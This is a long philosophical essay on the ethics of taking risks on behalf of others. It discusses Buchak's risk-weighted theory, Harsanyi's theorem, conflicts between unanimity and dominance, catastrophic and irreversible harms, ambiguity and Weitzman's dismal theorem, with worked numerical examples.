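Buchak's case for admitting volunteers gives little support to someone who wants to enrol another person. She answers the worry about imposing risks by arguing that we can't justify taking away a person's chance of a good result to spare him a bad one when he doesn't want us to. She requires that we know his wishes, and that they be well informed and not irrational. Neither the orphan nor an unconscious patient has expressed such a wish.

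In a passage that *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) reproduces from Mogensen, Buchak also writes that we may not choose a more than minimally risky gamble for another person without "some reason to think that he would take that gamble himself". Volunteering gives us that reason only for the person who volunteers, because volunteers are probably bolder than other people. Even in the Thai survey, about a third of respondents did not say they would join the riskier trial, and in the shoulder case Buchak thought a sizeable minority of refusers was enough to rule out the risk.

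The argument from volunteers removes one objection. If a bold attitude to risk can be reasonable, Hecht's chooser is not making a mistake about rationality when she adopts one. But she still needs to explain why she may adopt it for somebody else, and her only explanation is the threshold.

### Problems with the threshold

Thresholds produce sudden changes in what is permitted where nothing important seems to change. Hecht's condition allows the aid worker to be bold if success would take the orphan to exactly level 8, but not if it would take her to 7.9, though her life would be almost the same. Hecht could let the permission fade gradually as the best outcome falls below a decent life. But if a gamble that could take someone from 4 to 7 can justify some boldness, we would want to know why one that could take someone from 9 to 12 can't.

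A rule of maximising the chance of a decent life would have much worse results. A girl who was certain of level 7.9 would have no chance of a decent life without the scheme, so the rule would require the aid worker to gamble even with a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance that the girl would fall to level 2. Hecht's proposal avoids this because it permits a risk-seeking attitude without requiring it. With r(p) = √p, a girl at 7.9 should stay in the camp unless the scheme has at least a 54% chance of success, and a girl at 4 should stay if the chance is below 6.25%. The threshold then determines when a chooser may be risk-seeking, but the limits on how risk-seeking she may reasonably be are at least as vague as the limits of reasonable caution.

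It may also be unclear who is below the threshold. The Australian study cites interviews by Dubé and colleagues in which bioethicists and policy-makers described people with HIV as "otherwise healthy". People with HIV thought of their own health as vulnerable, even when treatment had suppressed the virus. Many HIV volunteers might fall below the threshold if it depends on how people see their own lives, but few would if it depends on medical measures. Similarly, an aid agency could gamble with a community's way of life because it has decided that way of life is not decent, even though the people who live there are fairly content.

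The most serious problem concerns the orphans who lose the gamble, because they are already badly off. If 1,000 orphans enter the scheme separately, each with a 20% chance of success, about 200 will reach level 10 and about 800 will fall from 4 to 2. Their total wellbeing will almost certainly be lower than if they had stayed, and the losses will fall on those who end up worst off. Buchak's answer about the researcher's 1,000 volunteers cannot be used here, since none of the orphans has said that the risk is worth it to her.

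Jonker draws the opposite conclusion from vulnerability, because a loss can trap a poor person permanently. Who is right in a given case probably depends on what happens after the cautious choice. Hecht's argument works only if the gamble is the orphan's only chance. If she can stay in the camp this year and apply to a better scheme next year, gambling now may take away that opportunity.

The chooser may also gain from taking the risk. A charity can publicise its 200 successes, and a researcher can publish her findings even if no volunteer gets better. In *Risking Other People's Money*, an experiment with a large and varied sample, people responded to bonuses and other incentives to take risks for others, with little apparent concern for those who would bear the results. A share in the winnings can make a chooser too bold, just as fear of blame can make her too cautious. Someone who stands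 to profit from the orphan's gamble is therefore badly placed to judge whether it is the orphan's only chance.

### Whether an ideal advisor could be bold

An ideal advisor has nothing to gain and knows the odds. If she is risk-neutral, she will recommend the scheme at 30% and reject it at 20%. If she has no risk attitude of her own, her advice depends on which attitudes are reasonable. On Nebel and Buchak's view, if these range from r(p) = p² to r(p) = √p, it is indeterminate which option is better for the orphan whenever the chance of success is between 6.25% and 50%. At 20%, she could then neither recommend the scheme nor object to it. But if no reasonable attitude is more risk-seeking than neutrality, the camp is better for the orphan whenever the chance is below 25%.

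Weirich rules out risk-seeking even for people choosing for themselves. Buchak defends it against the objection that we rightly deride people who play the lottery. She thinks we deride them because many overestimate their chances, many are cautious about everything else, and those who play repeatedly are nearly certain to lose overall. None of these reasons applies to someone who knows the odds, is consistently bold and gambles only once.

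Even if Buchak is right, an advisor estimating the orphan's attitude to risk should probably guess that she is cautious, like most people in Holt and Laury's experiments. But those people were choosing between sums of money, and someone facing a whole life in a camp might feel differently. The aid worker could ask adults who grew up there whether they would have wanted the chance. If nearly all of them said yes, she would have some reason to think the girl would take the gamble herself. The aid worker could then justify being bold by her estimate of the girl's attitude to risk, without relying on Hecht's threshold.

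## Maximising expected wellbeing when people disagree about risk

If the aid worker asks adults who grew up in the camp whether they would have wanted the chance, some will probably say yes and others no. Anyone who chooses for a group has this problem, because its members rarely share one attitude to risk. The simplest response is to ignore those attitudes and choose whatever gives the group the most expected wellbeing, as health ministries do when they maximise expected QALYs.

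### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for this policy is Harsanyi's. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit two of his papers with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. The 1953 paper contains his version of the choice from behind a veil of ignorance. The 1955 paper adds the social aggregation theorem, which needs no veil. It has three premises:

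1. Each person's preferences between prospects satisfy expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences between prospects satisfy it too.
3. Society respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does society, and if everyone is indifferent, so is society.

Everyone must also agree about the probabilities. Harsanyi proved that society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

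U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is, so its utility for a prospect can depend only on each person's expected utility. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two prospects. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two prospects, and society's must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities meets this condition for every pair of prospects.

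*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) illustrates what happens when a society doesn't simply add up people's wellbeing. Suppose one prospect gives two people 3 units of wellbeing each, and another gives 8 units to one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss, and nothing to the other. Each person expects 4 units from the second prospect, so if both are risk-neutral, both prefer it. But if society gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off one, the weighted average is 2 for the second prospect, whoever wins the toss, and 3 for the first. Society must then either override both people's preference or choose a prospect that it knows will turn out worse by its own measure.

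*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel, 2024) describes a stronger version of the theorem, due to Marc Fleurbaey, which doesn't assume that society follows expected utility theory. Besides some weak assumptions, it requires only that individuals follow the theory and that society respects unanimity and dominance. Dominance is the principle that we should choose an option if it gives a better result however things turn out. Someone who refuses to add up utilities therefore has to give up a principle that looks very modest.

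But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights. It is compatible with counting one person a hundred times as much as another, so equal weights need a separate assumption of impartiality. It also doesn't show that the utilities measure wellbeing, as the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out. Suppose Carla is risk-neutral and Dev is cautious in a way expected utility theory allows, so that his utility is the square root of his wellbeing. With equal weights, raising Carla from level 4 to level 9 adds 5 to the social total, while raising Dev from 4 to 9 adds only 1, even though they gain the same wellbeing and neither faces any risk. We could multiply Dev's utility by 5 to make these gains equal, but then raising Carla from 16 to 25 would add 9, while raising Dev from 16 to 25 would add 5.

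Harsanyi's sum is a sum of wellbeing only if everyone is neutral about risks to wellbeing. Cibinel, drawing on Sen and Weymark, presents the criticism that reading the sum this way assumes risk neutrality without giving a reason for it. I think the criticism is right, so the theorem can't justify making risk-neutral choices on behalf of people who aren't risk-neutral.

### Averaging over many choices

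Neutrality may still be the best policy for someone who chooses often, such as a ministry that funds one of Thoma's two treatments for many patients whose results are independent. Treatment 2 saves an average of 0.2 years per patient, so its expected advantage grows in proportion to the number of patients. The standard deviation of the total loss grows more slowly, because it is 5.4 years multiplied by the square root of that number. With 100 patients, the expected saving is less than half the standard deviation, but with 10,000 it is almost four times the standard deviation.

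| Number of patients | Chance that Treatment 2 costs more years in total | Years per patient a chooser with r(p) = p² would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.42 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.70 |
| 100 | 30% | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.83 |

A cautious chooser who considers the total across all patients will switch to Treatment 2 at about 230 patients, and at 10,000 she will choose almost as a risk-neutral person would. The number of patients has to be large, since Treatment 2 is more likely to turn out to be the worse choice with ten patients than with one. The results also have to be independent, and they are not when a single catastrophe affects everyone.

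A more basic difficulty is that averaging over many patients removes the uncertainty about the total but not the inequality between patients. About a tenth of them lose 18 years, however many there are. On Buchak's rank-weighted rule with I(p) = p², this is as bad as every patient losing 3.42 years, whether there are a thousand patients or a million, so someone who follows this rule would still fund Treatment 1. The averaging argument works only if the years that lucky patients keep fully make up for the years that unlucky ones lose.

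### Equal weight for each person

Utilitarians think a year of life counts the same whoever gets it. Following people's own attitudes to risk can conflict with this impartiality. Suppose two patients each have a 10% chance of losing 18 years, and a single dose of a drug would remove the danger for one of them. The expected benefit is 1.8 years either way, so a neutral chooser would toss a coin. But if we measure the benefit by each patient's own attitude, it is worth 3.42 years to a cautious patient with r(p) = p² and 0.92 to a bold one with r(p) = √p. The cautious patient would always get the dose, which would give the bold one a good reason to pretend to be cautious.

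This is a strong argument against letting attitudes to risk decide who gets scarce help. It is a weaker argument for neutrality, because someone can treat people impartially and still give priority to the worse off. Giving each person equal weight means giving each unit of wellbeing equal weight only if we have already rejected that priority. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey calls utilitarianism's indifference to how utility is distributed its most disturbing feature, and notes that many analysts consider it fatal.

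### Ann and Bob

The case for neutrality looks better when we consider what can happen if a chooser tries to respect several attitudes to risk at once. Suppose a hospital has one course of an established drug and one course of a new drug for two patients, Ann and Bob. The new drug has an even chance of taking whoever receives it to a wellbeing level of 10, and otherwise leaves them at 0. The established drug would certainly take Ann to 4 or Bob to 5. Ann is risk-averse, with r(p) = p², and Bob is risk-seeking, with r(p) = √p.

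| Option | If the new drug works | If it fails | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Bob gets the new drug | Ann 4, Bob 10 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | 4 | 7.07 |
| Y: Ann gets the new drug | Ann 10, Bob 5 | Ann 0, Bob 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Both patients prefer X. If the new drug works, Y leaves them at wellbeing levels of 10 and 5, and X leaves them at 10 and 4. If it fails, Y leaves them at 5 and 0, and X leaves them at 4 and 0. So if it doesn't matter which patient is at which level, Y is better whether or not the drug works, and dominance requires choosing it even though unanimity requires choosing X.

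The same conflict arises with other numbers. Ann would swap the new drug for any certain level above 2.5, while Bob would swap it only for a certain level above 7.07. Any two different levels between those figures will produce the conflict, provided the lower one is Ann's. Two such levels exist whenever two people value the same gamble differently, however slight the difference.

Simon Blessenohl proved a general result of this kind in *Risk attitudes and social choice* (2020). Cibinel's earlier article, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), summarises the resulting dilemma. It seems that we must sometimes choose either an act that everyone disprefers or one that is sure to turn out worse than some other act. According to Nebel, Blessenohl's proof puts considerably weaker constraints on social preferences than Buchak's theory does. So we can't escape the dilemma by combining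 Ann's valuations with Bob's in some cleverer way.

Egalitarians already knew about conflicts between unanimity and dominance, and many had given up unanimity. In the example with 8 units and nothing, we know in advance that somebody will end up with nothing, and concern for that person can justify overriding what both people want. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that Blessenohl's conflicts also arise where the standard arguments against unanimity don't apply. Even a utilitarian who doesn't care about equality has to choose between Ann and Bob's shared preference and a total that is one unit higher whatever happens.

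### One attitude for everybody

The conflict between Ann and Bob disappears if the hospital applies the same attitude to both of them. Suppose it gives an even chance a weight of w. Then X is worth 4 + 10w in total and Y is worth 5 + 10w, so Y is better by one unit whether the hospital is cautious, neutral or bold. But this respects unanimity only among the preferences Ann and Bob would have if they shared the hospital's attitude, and it overrides their actual preferences.

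Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat defend a restriction of this kind in a 2021 manuscript that *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes. They accept unanimity and a weak form of dominance, which forbids choosing an option if another is certain to produce more total utility and distribute it more equally. They argue that we will violate one of these principles unless we choose with a single risk-neutral or risk-averse attitude. They take this as some support for applying one attitude to everybody, at least sometimes, but grant that a duty to defer to people's known attitudes could outweigh it.

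A shared bold attitude fails because it can lead people to choose a lower total and less equality. If two people both have r(p) = √p, each prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 6. They both want the gamble even if exactly one of them will win the 10, though two certain 6s would give them a higher total, 12, and perfect equality. If they are both cautious, with r(p) = p², they may prefer two certain 4s to the gamble. That lowers the total from 10 to 8 but makes them equal, so their preference doesn't violate the weak form of dominance.

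However, Nebel proved that unanimity and dominance can conflict even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, if that attitude violates the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, results that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The popular choices in Allais's puzzle violate this principle, and we can illustrate Nebel's result by dividing Allais's gambles between two people, Eva and Finn, who both have r(p) = p².

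| Tickets | Option P: Eva, Finn | Option Q: Eva, Finn |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.005 |
| 10 | 1, 2 | 2, 1.005 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.005, 1 |
| Value to each | 1, 0.020 | 0.990, 0.017 |

Eva and Finn both prefer P. Eva likes its certainty, and Finn, who will probably get almost nothing anyway, wants the chance of getting 2. But Q gives the pair a higher total and a smaller gap on every ticket, so even the weak form of dominance rules out P.

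We can avoid this by being cautious in a way that expected utility theory allows. A ministry could, for example, assign everybody a utility equal to the square root of their wellbeing and maximise the expected sum. People who really had that utility function would never unanimously reject the ministry's choice, and the ministry would never choose an option that was sure to turn out worse by its own standard. This rule gives more weight to gains for people who have less, so it isn't neutral about wellbeing. These results are therefore evidence for expected utility theory and for treating everyone's risks alike, but they don't show that the shared attitude to risk should be neutral.

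### Nebel's case against the veil

Nebel uses the same kind of conflict against Buchak's argument that society should adopt rank-weighted utilitarianism. Buchak doesn't discuss how society should choose when it is uncertain which distribution a policy will produce. Nebel considers four prospects for two people, Cat and Dan. There are two equally likely states, and the weighting is equivalent to r(p) = p² throughout.

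| Prospect | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan | Rank-weighted value in each state | Value to Cat, Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Society could calculate the rank-weighted value of each state and then apply the risk function to the results. It would then choose C, at 32, over D, at 31.5, although Cat and Dan both prefer D. D gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of wellbeing as C does, so they would prefer it with any sensible attitude to risk. C looks safer only because its value to society is the same in both states, but it doesn't make Cat or Dan any safer.

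If society instead calculates what each prospect is worth to Cat and to Dan and then applies rank weights to the two people, it will choose E, at 32, over D, at 31.5. But D gives the better distribution in both states. Nebel imagines that we could find out which state we are in by turning over a napkin. We know that we would choose D whatever the napkin said, so we would have to refuse to look in order to end up with E, even if looking gave everyone a small benefit.

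Behind Buchak's veil, a person doesn't know whether she is Cat or Dan or which state is actual, so she considers four equally likely positions. She prefers F to both C and E. Her preference for F over C violates dominance, because C gives a better distribution in each state. Her preference for F over E violates unanimity, because both Cat and Dan prefer E.

Nebel thinks the results undermine Buchak's argument from her theory of rational choice to her rule for distribution, but doesn't claim to have refuted either. The results are awkward for Buchak because her theory of individual choice implies dominance, and because she wants policies that we can justify to each person. If she kept the rank-weighted rule and dropped the veil, she would still have to give up one of the two principles, though not both.

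### Giving up dominance

In Ann and Bob's case, dominance may not be the principle to keep. If the hospital had plenty of both drugs, Ann would take the established one and Bob the new one, which is X. Few people would think the hospital should make them swap, which would give Y. Although Y is certain to produce a better set of levels, it isn't certain to be better for anyone, because Ann does worse under Y if the new drug fails and Bob does worse if it works.

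One could also deny that Y turns out better. If the new drug fails, Bob ends up at 0 under X after a gamble he wanted, whereas Ann ends up at 0 under Y after a gamble she would have refused. Her complaint is stronger than his, and perhaps that matters more than one unit of wellbeing. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* offers a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma along these lines, by taking attitudes to risk into account through the complaints people could make.

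Cibinel's later paper shows that this solution has a serious drawback, because it makes the value of a result depend on something other than wellbeing. In the paper's example, one policy gives two people 10 and 0, with even chances of who gets the 10, and another gives each of them 5. If both people are bold and prefer the gamble, unanimity implies that the gamble is better. Its two possible results are equally good, so each result must be better than 5 for both people, or the gamble couldn't be the better policy. If both people are cautious, the same reasoning implies that 5 for both is the better result. The ranking of the results therefore changes with people's attitudes to risk, even though the levels of wellbeing stay the same.

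Cibinel argues that theories which accept this conclusion either fail to respect the value of wellbeing in an important way or give some people priority because of their attitudes to risk, even when there is no risk. Dev's case had the second problem. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) finds a similar tension in measuring how well off a single individual is. It shows that we can't combine rationality, respect for the person's preferences, and a principle that keeps attitudes to risk out of the assessment of riskless situations.

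Cibinel also reports that Mogensen draws a more general lesson from the work of Blessenohl, Nebel and others, namely that the reason for respecting people's preferences about risk is incompatible with consequentialism. Consequentialism is the view that we should judge acts by how good their results are. Mogensen's claim seems plausible for Ann and Bob. The best reason to choose X is that they both want it, and a doctor can act on that reason without believing that X will have better results.

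### What people would accept for themselves

A neutral chooser gives up unanimity instead. This is sometimes easy to defend, since people may agree only because they have all made the same mistake. Cibinel therefore limits the unanimity principle to cases in which everyone has the same evidence, cares about their own wellbeing and takes a reasonable attitude to risk. He finds it very hard to resist in those cases.

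Suppose that 10,000 patients all have r(p) = p² and that each would lose 2 years of life under Treatment 1, so they all prefer it to the gamble of Treatment 2. A risk-neutral ministry funds only Treatment 2, and about 1,000 of them lose 18 years each. The ministry can reply that the other 9,000 lost nothing, that the patients together kept about 2,000 more years than they would have under Treatment 1, and that it counted every patient's years equally. If the patients were cautious only as a way of pursuing more years of life, it can add that it served their ends.

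This reply would be stronger if the ministry had no alternative, but it could have funded both treatments and let each patient choose. That would have saved fewer years of life, but nobody could have complained of being forced to gamble. Neutrality is easier to defend when everyone must live with the same decision, such as how much to spend on a city's flood defences, because any policy will then override somebody's preferences. A neutral policy at least gives nobody extra influence for being, or claiming to be, more anxious than their neighbours.

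### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Risk neutrality can also favour a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a smaller benefit that is certain. Suppose a ministry can either give 1,000 patients an extra year of life for certain or fund research with a one-in-a-million chance of giving an extra year to each of 8 billion people. The research is worth 8,000 years of life in expectation, so a risk-neutral ministry funds it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

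In practice, the ministry should doubt the estimate. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a hundred million, and at the lower probability the research would be worth only 80 years. But this objection doesn't apply if the estimate is right.

A cautious attitude to risk doesn't rule out every long shot. With r(p) = p², the research is worth about three days of life in total, so the ministry treats the patients. But it would fund the research if the possible benefit were more than a million billion years. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every way of avoiding such conclusions has a serious drawback. If we start with the certain benefit to 1,000 patients and repeatedly cut its probability by a tenth while doubling the number of people it would help, each change looks like an improvement, both to a neutral chooser and to one with r(p) =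 p². After 132 changes, the chance of helping anyone is less than one in a million. To reject this final gamble, we must refuse one of the changes or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold can mean ignoring many deaths. Suppose a pollutant gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If we ignore the risk to each of them, we ignore about 100 deaths. If we apply the threshold to the total number of deaths instead, whether one person's risk counts depends on how many other people share it.

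A cautious attitude gives more weight to small probabilities of harm. To avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion years of life, a risk-neutral ministry would give up to 8,000 years for certain, while a ministry with r(p) = p² would give up almost 16,000.

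## What changes when the harm is catastrophic or cannot be undone

A ministry that weighs a tiny chance of losing 8 billion years of life against a smaller certain loss treats the catastrophe as an ordinary loss multiplied many times. Most people don't react to catastrophes that way. Several hundred people die on Austria's roads in a typical year, but the country held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, as Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk*.

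Disasters may seem to call for special caution because they harm many people at once, because nobody can undo them, or because nobody knows how likely they are. These features often occur together, but they affect the choice differently, and some matter even to a risk-neutral chooser.

### A danger that everyone shares

A 1% chance that all 8 billion people die has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of 80 million, so someone who is risk-neutral about total deaths will be indifferent between them. Someone who applies r(p) = p² to total deaths would accept up to about 159 million certain deaths to avoid the 1% chance.

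When a danger would kill either everyone or no one, losses don't average out as they do across a hospital's patients. Repeating the risk makes catastrophe more likely. If humanity ran a 1% risk of extinction every year for a century, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving, and the years it had survived would not make up for extinction if it came.

This removes one argument for risk neutrality but does not provide one for caution. It also makes the choice of attitude to risk more important. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, points out that differences in attitude affect choices most when a gamble happens only once and its worst outcome is far worse than the others.

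The 80 million deaths could also come about in more than one way:

| Prospect | Each person's chance of dying | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A: one danger threatens everybody | 1% | 8 billion with probability 1%, otherwise none |
| B: everybody faces a separate danger | 1% | Almost exactly 80 million |
| C: 80 million known people will die | 100% for them, 0% for everyone else | Exactly 80 million |

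C seems unfair to the people who are sure to die. But A and B give each person the same gamble, so anyone who judges policies by what each person's gamble is worth to that person must rank A and B equally. This is true whether the chooser defers to people's own attitudes to risk or assumes the most cautious reasonable one. Someone who thinks A is worse than B therefore needs a reason other than the value of each person's gamble to that person.

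The most obvious reason is that some losses occur only when many people die at once. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together. If each flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing, flying separately cuts the chance of losing both to one in a million but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one. In A, nobody would be left to rebuild, and all future generations would be lost too. A risk-neutral chooser who counts these further losses will prefer B.

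Risking death together can also be better than risking it separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, none of them will have to mourn the others.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die with the certain death of 200. He would prioritize preventing the first, because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

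Surveys give little support to this kind of priority. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger and Treich find more evidence against aversion to catastrophe than for it. But most of the studies they review involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people may be unable to feel how much worse a larger number is, so their answers are weak evidence about extinction.

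Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a monetary value per life, so it is neutral between A and B. Some European safety rules set a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people, and some of these rules are stricter about large accidents, lowering the maximum more than in proportion to the number killed. If the maximum falls with the square of that number, the limit for accidents that kill at least 100 people is a hundredth of the limit for those that kill at least ten.

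### Why avoiding catastrophe conflicts with sharing risk

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that sharing risks fairly conflicts with reducing the danger of catastrophe. He assumed that a chooser cares about the number of deaths and that people's risks are independent.

Suppose two workers have independent chances p₁ and p₂ of dying, and D(k) is how bad it is for k of them to die, with D(0) = 0. The expected badness is:

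(p₁ + p₂)D(1) + p₁p₂[D(2) − 2D(1)]

If one worker has a 20% risk and the other has none, they cannot both die. If each has a 10% risk, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that both die. The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 80% to 81%. For a given total risk, the chance that both die, p₁p₂, is largest when the two risks are equal. Equal risks are therefore better only if D(2) is less than 2D(1), that is, if two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Someone averse to catastrophe thinks they are more than twice as bad, so they must prefer to concentrate the risk on one worker.

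People have given conflicting answers when asked to choose between these aims. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked participants to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk of death for every member. When the group had 100 people, 100 of the 118 participants chose the single certain death. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk.

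Keeney's assumption of independence matters because people can sometimes share a risk without any chance of dying together. Suppose one of two firefighters must do a job that has a 20% chance of killing whoever does it. If they toss a coin for it, each has a 10% chance of dying, and at most one of them will die. In most large disasters, by contrast, the same event threatens everyone. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends Keeney's result to dependent risks and works out when greater equality and greater correlation make a situation more catastrophic.

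The coin toss gives the firefighters equal chances, but their fates may still be very different. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes equality of chances before the uncertainty is resolved from equality of outcomes afterward. Stefánsson illustrates equality of outcomes with the only two doctors in a remote village. Under one option, exactly one of them will die, and each is equally likely to be the one. Under the other, they have an even chance of both dying or both living. The second option guarantees that they share a fate, but it may leave the village without a doctor.

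Fleurbaey's approach to risky social choices favours the shared fate. For each outcome, we find the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, and then we take the expected value of that level. Suppose being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, and we express our dislike of inequality by averaging the square roots of people's levels and squaring the result. If only one of the two doctors dies, the equivalent level is 0.25. If both live it is 1, and if both die it is 0, so an equal chance of each has an expected value of 0.5.

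By the same calculation, A (a 1% chance that everyone dies) scores 0.99 and B (80 million scattered deaths) scores about 0.98. So if we count only people now alive and ignore how deaths affect survivors, concern for equality slightly favors A. Few people would accept that as an overall judgment about extinction, but it shows that fairness among the people at risk can't explain why extinction would be especially bad.

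Other rules can express aversion to catastrophe, including one by Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber that combines people's wellbeing by multiplication. But under rules that are sensitive to catastrophe, whether a policy is good often depends on the wellbeing of people it doesn't affect, even people long dead. According to *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), a rule in Fleurbaey's family can ignore the wellbeing of the dead only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form. It seems simpler to count what a catastrophe destroys besides the lives of its immediate victims, since that doesn't require treating deaths differently when they happen together.

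### The value of waiting

A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at a bearable cost. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility can give even a risk-neutral decision-maker a reason to wait. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

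Suppose a project has a 0.8 probability of adding 30 units of wellbeing and a 0.2 probability of removing 100. Waiting reduces the possible gain to 27, but if we learn while waiting that the project would do harm, we can cancel it and lose nothing.

| Policy | Good world (80%) | Bad world (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | −100 | 4.0 |
| Wait, find out which world it is, and act only in the good one | 27 | 0 | 21.6 |
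| Wait, find out nothing, and act anyway | 27 | −100 | 1.6 |

Acting now is better than never acting, but waiting for the information is better still, by 17.6 units, because it lets us avoid a loss of 100 in exchange for a slightly smaller gain. If we would learn nothing by waiting, we should act now, since waiting would only reduce the gain.

Suppose a trial never raises a false alarm but detects the bad world only some of the time. Waiting for its result is worth 1.6 plus 20 times the probability of detection, so waiting is better than acting now if that probability is above 12%. Even a poor test may therefore be worth a delay, provided there really is a test and the chooser is prepared to cancel the project if the test detects the bad world.

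The result also depends on the harm being irreversible. If we could act now, notice that we were in the bad world and repair the damage after losing only 10 units, acting now would be worth 22, slightly more than waiting would be.

A cautious chooser has an additional reason to hold back. With r(p) = p², she values acting now at −16.8, so she won't act on what she currently knows, even if she can never learn more. A risk-neutral chooser would wait for useful information but would act if none were available.

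Delay can cause irreversible losses too. If patients would die before a new treatment reached them, and this loss amounted to 20 units in either world, waiting for full information would be worth only 1.6. Delay in deploying powerful AI might cause similar losses. In climate policy, a government that allows high emissions while it learns more may not be able to remove the gas, but one that builds equipment to cut emissions may not be able to recover the money. Since either loss may be irreversible, we have to decide which government should wait by comparing what each stands to lose and what each could learn in time to make a difference.

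### When the probabilities are poorly known

In the examples so far, we assumed that we knew the probabilities. In *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) argue that much of our uncertainty about the climate is hard to express in probabilities, which limits the usefulness of expected utility theory.

This is ambiguity, which many people dislike even when it doesn't change their best estimate, as Stefánsson's two coins illustrate. Suppose we know only that the bad world has a probability between 10% and 30%. The expected value of acting now is then between 17 and −9. The maxmin expected utility rule compares options only by their lowest expected value, so it recommends never acting, which is worth 0. In her lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, Buchak describes a more flexible rule, which uses a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most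 optimistic values. Someone who weights them equally values acting now at 4, and someone who gives the pessimistic value more than about 65% of the weight will refuse to act.

If waiting would reveal which world we are in, this disagreement disappears, because waiting is better than acting now at both ends of the range. Waiting is worth 24.3 if the probability of the bad world is 10% and 18.9 if it is 30%. It is better than acting now whenever that probability exceeds about 3%.

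Aversion to ambiguity is separate from the caution that Buchak's risk function represents, and a person can have either without the other. Aversion to ambiguity concerns which probabilities to use, while Buchak's risk function represents how much weight to give the worse outcomes once we have those probabilities. Aversion to ambiguity also doesn't always favour precautions, since the effects of a precaution may be hard to predict. For example, spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet might lower the estimated risk but make the probabilities much less certain.

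In *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy*, Chambers and Melkonyan (2016) show that analyses of climate policy can lead to opposite recommendations under ambiguity even if everyone agrees on how much to discount the future, how averse to risk to be and how much ambiguity there is. Experiments don't settle which attitude toward ambiguity to adopt. Rheinberger and Treich report that people often prefer ambiguity when they face losses or unlikely events, which describes most catastrophes.

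#### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a poor understanding of extreme outcomes can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. We have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so our probabilities for extreme warming may have a "fat tail", meaning they fall slowly as the outcomes get worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no limit.

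The expected loss from a collapse can be infinite even when a collapse is unlikely. Suppose people's utility from consumption is −1/c, where c is the fraction of their present consumption that they still have. Each time c halves, −1/c doubles in size. Suppose also that the chance of a collapse is one in a thousand, and that each further halving of consumption is half as likely as the one before. Each possible level of collapse then adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and because there are infinitely many levels, the total is infinite. If each further halving were only an eighth as likely as the one before, the total would be finite and small.

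Weitzman's theorem shows that, under his assumptions, making an extra unit of future consumption certain has infinite value today. His argument uses expected utility theory and the diminishing returns of consumption, so even a chooser who is risk-neutral about wellbeing faces the same problem.

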